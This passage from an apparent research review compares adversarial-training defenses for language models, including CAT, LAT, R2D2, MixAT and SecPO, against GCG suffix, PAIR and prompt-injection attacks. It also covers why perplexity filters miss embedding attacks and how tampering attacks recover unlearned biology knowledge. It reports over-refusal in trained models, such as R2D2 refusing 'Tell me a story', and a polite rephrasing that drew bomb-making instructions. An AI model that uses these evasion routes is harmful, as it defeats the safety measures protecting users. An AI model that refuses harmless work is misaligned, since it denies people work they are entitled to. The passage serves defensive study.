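The methods differ mainly in which changes δ they allow. R2D2 allows GCG suffixes. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) moves the embedding of each token in the request by at most ε and adds no tokens. For models with seven billion parameters, Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 7.5% of the average length of a token embedding.

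Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes a similar bounded change to the residual stream at a later layer. He and colleagues write its loss for a classifier as

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max over H̃ near H of ℓ(f(x; H̃), y)

Here y is the correct label, H is the residual stream at the chosen layer, and f(x; H̃) is the model's output after H̃ replaces H. In their own version, He and colleagues freeze the model and train only a small correction to its activations. Correcting only the last token left the classifier vulnerable to suffix attacks, because attention carries changes from the earlier suffix tokens to the last one. Correcting a window of tokens, away from the final layers, worked much better.

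CAT trains a model against slight changes to the embeddings at existing positions, while a GCG suffix adds about twenty new positions. Any protection CAT gives against GCG therefore has to come from generalization beyond the changes used in training.

### How well vector training protects against text

The table shows how CAT changed the success rates, in percent, of GCG and of PAIR, which writes fluent prompts. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tested 100 requests and sampled five replies to each attack prompt. The other two studies used 40 HarmBench requests.

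| Model | GCG, before → after | PAIR, before → after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| Phi-3-mini | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| Zephyr 7B | 75 → 5 | 87.5 → 10 | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| Zephyr 7B | 85 → 12.5 | 97.5 → 55 | *MixAT* |
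| Llama 3 8B | 47.5 → 7.5 | 67.5 → 70 | *MixAT* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70 → 5 | 82.5 → 72.5 | *MixAT* |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70 → 12.5 | 97.5 → 65 | *MixAT* |
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | Fu and Wang |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | Fu and Wang |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | Fu and Wang |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | Fu and Wang |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | Fu and Wang |
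| Gemma 2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | Fu and Wang |

GCG's success rate fell in all 15 tests, from an average of about 60% to 11%. PAIR's average fell from 56% to 31%, though its success rate barely changed in several tests. The protection seems to come from the vector attacks and not just the additional training. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained two models similarly but without attacks, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points.

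PAIR may succeed more often because its prompts differ so much from the original request. CAT trains the model on inputs close to a request's wording, and a role-play scene of several sentences is far from that wording.

Results from *MixAT* support this explanation. The method rewrites a request using one of forty persuasion strategies, then applies CAT's small vector changes. On Zephyr, this lowered PAIR's success rate to 0%, compared with 55% after CAT, and GCG's was 12.5%. Training on the rewritten requests without vector changes lowered PAIR's rate to 15%, but GCG still succeeded 55% of the time. On Llama 3, GCG's success rate was 47.5% before this text-only training and 52.5% after it. The vector changes therefore provided most of the protection against suffixes, even though the training included no suffixes.

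R2D2 trains on suffixes directly, which makes it the natural comparison. It reduced GCG's success rate on Zephyr to 0% in both studies that tested it, but requests rewritten with persuasion strategies still succeeded 65% of the time. The studies got opposite results with PAIR. Xhonneux and colleagues report a success rate of 60% against R2D2 in their results table (40% in the text) and 10% against CAT. *MixAT* reports 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against the published CAT model. These gaps are too large to be chance, even with 40 requests, so the results must depend partly on how each team ran PAIR. An attacker who can try several methods does well against either defense, since at least one of the attacks succeeded on 77.5% of requests to the R2D2 model and 70% of requests to the published CAT model.

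LAT has had less consistent results. Against the published LAT version of Llama 3, GCG had a 0% success rate and PAIR had a 20% success rate. When the *MixAT* team trained its own version with the published code, the rates were 17.5% and 37.5%. On Zephyr, one form of LAT reduced GCG's success rate only from 85% to 45%. Another reduced it to 20%, but the model's MMLU score fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

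This protection does not work against an attacker who can change vectors freely, as in the embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues. When Xhonneux and colleagues attacked their trained models again without the limit ε, the loss on the harmful target fell to about zero for every model.

### The cost in usefulness

Fu and Wang measured usefulness by how often a language model rated each model's answers above those of an older reference model. Averaged over six models, this figure fell from 83% to 47% after CAT. It fell most for Mistral, from 91% to 16%, and least for Qwen 2.5, from 91% to 77%.

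These losses make the low PAIR rates in Fu and Wang's tests less impressive, because a model that gives poor answers or refuses too much also gives fewer harmful answers. Xhonneux and colleagues trained an earlier version of Mistral, and it kept most of its conversational ability, scoring 5.8 out of 10 on MT-Bench compared with 6.7 before training. PAIR still succeeded against that model 77.5% of the time.

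R2D2 also causes excessive refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of HarmBench, such as "Tell me a story", and the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and the same change of phrasing made it answer a request for bomb-making instructions. R2D2 had apparently trained the model to refuse commands phrased like those in its training data. Models trained with CAT answered between 65% (Phi-3-mini) and 100% (Gemma and Mistral) of the harmless requests.

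CAT did less well on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. In the *MixAT* tests, the published CAT version of Zephyr answered 50.8% of them, compared with 33.6% for R2D2 and 98.8% for the original model.

Standard benchmarks can miss this problem because testers usually run them without the chat template, and the model might refuse only when the template is present. Xhonneux and colleagues asked three versions of Zephyr 5,700 MMLU questions with the template. The original refused none, the CAT version refused 217, and the R2D2 version refused 308.

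Fu and Wang tried to reduce the loss of usefulness by adding a penalty to CAT that evens out the embedding table's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. With the penalty, Vicuna's preference rate rose from 37% to 65%, but Llama 3's fell from 46% to 30%.

### A proof for a simplified model

The penalty comes from a proof about why vector training might protect against changes to the input. Fu and Wang study a one-layer transformer without softmax that learns a linear rule from N examples in its prompt. Training moves the examples' embeddings by up to ε. At test time, an attacker instead moves the last M examples themselves, before the embedding step, by up to ρ. Apart from constant factors, the model's expected error under attack is at most

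(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix and σ_min is the smallest of them. A larger ε in training lowers this limit. If the embedding matrix stays the same and σ_min = 1, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the first term, and raising it to 2 divides the term by 17.

This proof gives a reason to expect some transfer from embeddings to inputs, but it does not explain CAT's success against GCG. Its inputs are continuous vectors, so it does not cover jumps from one token to another. It also gives only an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may not fall when the limit does. In practice, training also changes the embedding matrix, which can offset part of the gain.

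### A negative result for prompt injection

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests vector training as a defense against prompt injection. To resist prompt injection, the model has to judge an instruction by where it appears, not by whether it is harmful.

They started from a method that trains Llama-3.1-8B on fixed text attacks to prefer the answer to the user's real request. They then added ten free vectors to each text attack and optimized these for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injection. They tried both step counts with the vectors in each of three places, which gave six configurations. The table gives percentages, with the five-step result first.

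| Training | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 46.5 | 82.9 |
| Fixed text attacks | 1.8 | 46.7 | 84.4 |
| Vectors at random points in the injection | 7.0 / 4.4 | 45.3 / 40.4 | 82.6 / 79.8 |
| Vectors between sentences | 3.3 / 2.2 | 45.2 / 25.9 | 83.0 / 69.7 |
| Vectors at the end of the injection | 4.4 / 2.2 | 46.7 / 38.9 | 83.5 / 80.4 |

None of the six did better than the fixed text attacks alone. Ten steps gave more protection than five but reduced the model's general abilities. In one case, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by almost half.

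These success rates come from an easy test that used six fixed templates, much like the attacks in training. When an attacker could search through up to 800 injections per request, the model with a 1.8% rate in the table followed an injection 89.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues report no such search against the six vector-trained models, so vector training could still have helped against stronger attacks.

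Training on stronger text attacks gave much better results. For each training example, a language model tried 240 injections, and the training used the most effective one. This lowered the success rate of the 800-attempt search from 89.1% to 29.2%. A new loss, SecPO, lowered it further to 12.3%. The usual loss keeps the model close to its original, insecure behavior on the attacked input, while SecPO keeps it close to the original model's behavior on the same input without the injection.

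After this training, GCG with white-box access succeeded only 5.8% of the time, even though the training had used only readable injections. In *MixAT*, by contrast, training on rewritten requests alone gave little protection against GCG. The two studies differ in their tasks, losses and strength of training attacks, so either result could depend on the setting.

### Filters that work only on text

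Some defenses cannot protect against both kinds of attack, even in principle. A perplexity filter blocks prompts that a language model finds hard to predict. For a prompt of n tokens, the perplexity is

exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

If a request has ten tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20. Adding a suffix of twenty unlikely tokens, each with a probability of 1/10,000, would raise the perplexity of the whole prompt to about 1,260, which a filter can easily catch. Chen and colleagues say this is why they left gradient-based attacks out of their main tests.

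Directional ablation doesn't change the text, so the perplexity stays at 20. An embedding attack uses free vectors that aren't tokens, so they have no perplexity to measure. Anyone who can make these attacks controls the model's computation and could switch off the filter anyway.

### Can activation attacks predict text attacks?

Che and colleagues tested whether developers could use attacks on a model's internals to predict its weakness to new prompts. They compared five text attacks, including GCG and PAIR, with six "tampering" attacks. Two of these change activations, one at the embeddings and one at a later layer. The other four change the weights through pruning or fine-tuning. Every attack was universal, so none could work just by forcing one particular answer.

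In the larger experiment, which did not involve refusals, Che and colleagues applied eight methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B. They saved eight versions of the model during each training run and added one published model, for a total of 65. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised a model's score on a multiple-choice biology test. The original model scored 70%, and guessing gives about 25%. The next table shows scores for four of the methods, in percent.

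| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Representation rerouting resisted all five text attacks almost completely, but tampering recovered most of the knowledge, so resistance to text attacks did not mean resistance to tampering. But the last column mostly reflects fine-tuning, which was especially effective, so it does not show how much activation attacks could recover. TAR resisted tampering best but left the model barely able to write fluently.

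Across the 65 models, the embedding attack and the later-layer attack both tended to be more successful on models where the best text attack was more successful. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation across all eleven attacks, which suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses.

The correlation is weaker evidence than 65 models might suggest, because almost all of them came from eight training runs and so are not independent. Che and colleagues do not treat their p-values as a formal test. Some of the correlation may also reflect how far unlearning had progressed in each model. A model from early in unlearning still has most of its knowledge, so no attack can raise its score by much. Che and colleagues gave such models less weight, which reduces this problem.

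Che and colleagues also tried text attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, and the correlations were weaker. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text still predicted the success of these attacks, but they do not report this for the two activation attacks. In another test, they predicted the result of the worst text attack on each model from the results of four other attacks. Allowing tampering attacks among the four modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual results, from 0.77 to 0.83.

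In a second experiment, on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, there was no clear correlation between tampering attacks and text attacks. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one. The tampering attacks did correlate well with Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads its requests over several turns. But one of the nine models had been fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and in such a small group, a single model that is weak against every attack can produce a high correlation.

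Developers may care less about correlation than about a cautious estimate of the harm text attacks could do, one that is no lower than what any text attack will achieve. Fine-tuning attacks nearly provided such an estimate. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and matched or beat the secret attacks on 60. Che and colleagues do not report a similar result for activation attacks.

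For jailbreaks, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under vector attacks and its loss under GCG. Their reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they used only four models, all versions of Gemma 2B. The correlation shows that the two losses moved together as the training settings changed, but not that vector attacks can rank different models by their resistance to GCG.

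### The worst-case argument

There is also a logical argument for testing models with activation attacks. At any given layer, the rest of the model works only from the residual stream at all token positions. Every text produces some state of this stream. If the model's reply is safe for every possible state, it must therefore be safe for every text:

worst harm over all texts ≤ worst harm over all states

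Che and colleagues compare testing under extreme conditions to designing a building for several times its expected load.

The inequality holds only if the activation attack can reach every state that text can produce. An embedding attack that freely chooses twenty vectors after the request can reach every state that a twenty-token suffix can produce, because each token's embedding is a vector it could choose. Directional ablation does not meet the condition because it changes each activation in one fixed way. Resistance to ablation alone, as in *Fail-Closed Alignment*, therefore does not guarantee resistance to suffix attacks.

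Passing the test also requires a search that would find a harmful state if one existed. Gradient descent can fail to find one in an unsafe model because the model's gradients are uninformative. Xhonneux and colleagues ran their unlimited attack partly to rule this out.

The main difficulty in practice is that no model is likely to pass. If a model can write a harmful answer, some hidden state will probably make it do so, and the unlimited attack succeeded on every model that Xhonneux and colleagues tried. A model can pass if the attack is limited to small changes, but a suffix can then produce states that the test didn't cover.

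For example, suppose a model's state is a single number. A harmful request on its own produces the state 1, and adding a suffix can change the state only to 0, 3 or 7. Model A complies only when the state is between 4 and 6, and model B only when it is above 6.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Any state | Complies at 5 | Complies at 8 |
| States within 1 of the request | Always refuses | Always refuses |
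| All available suffixes | Always refuses | Complies at 7 |

Models A and B both fail the unlimited activation test and pass the limited one, so neither test shows that only model A is safe against every suffix.

Mishra and colleagues proved that steered activations almost never match those of any prompt, so real models may well resemble model A in some respects. But a prompt can have the same effect without producing the same activations, so testers still have to search for such a prompt to find out whether text can also cause a failure found by an activation attack. They could start with a suffix search that aims for the harmful state the activation attack found.
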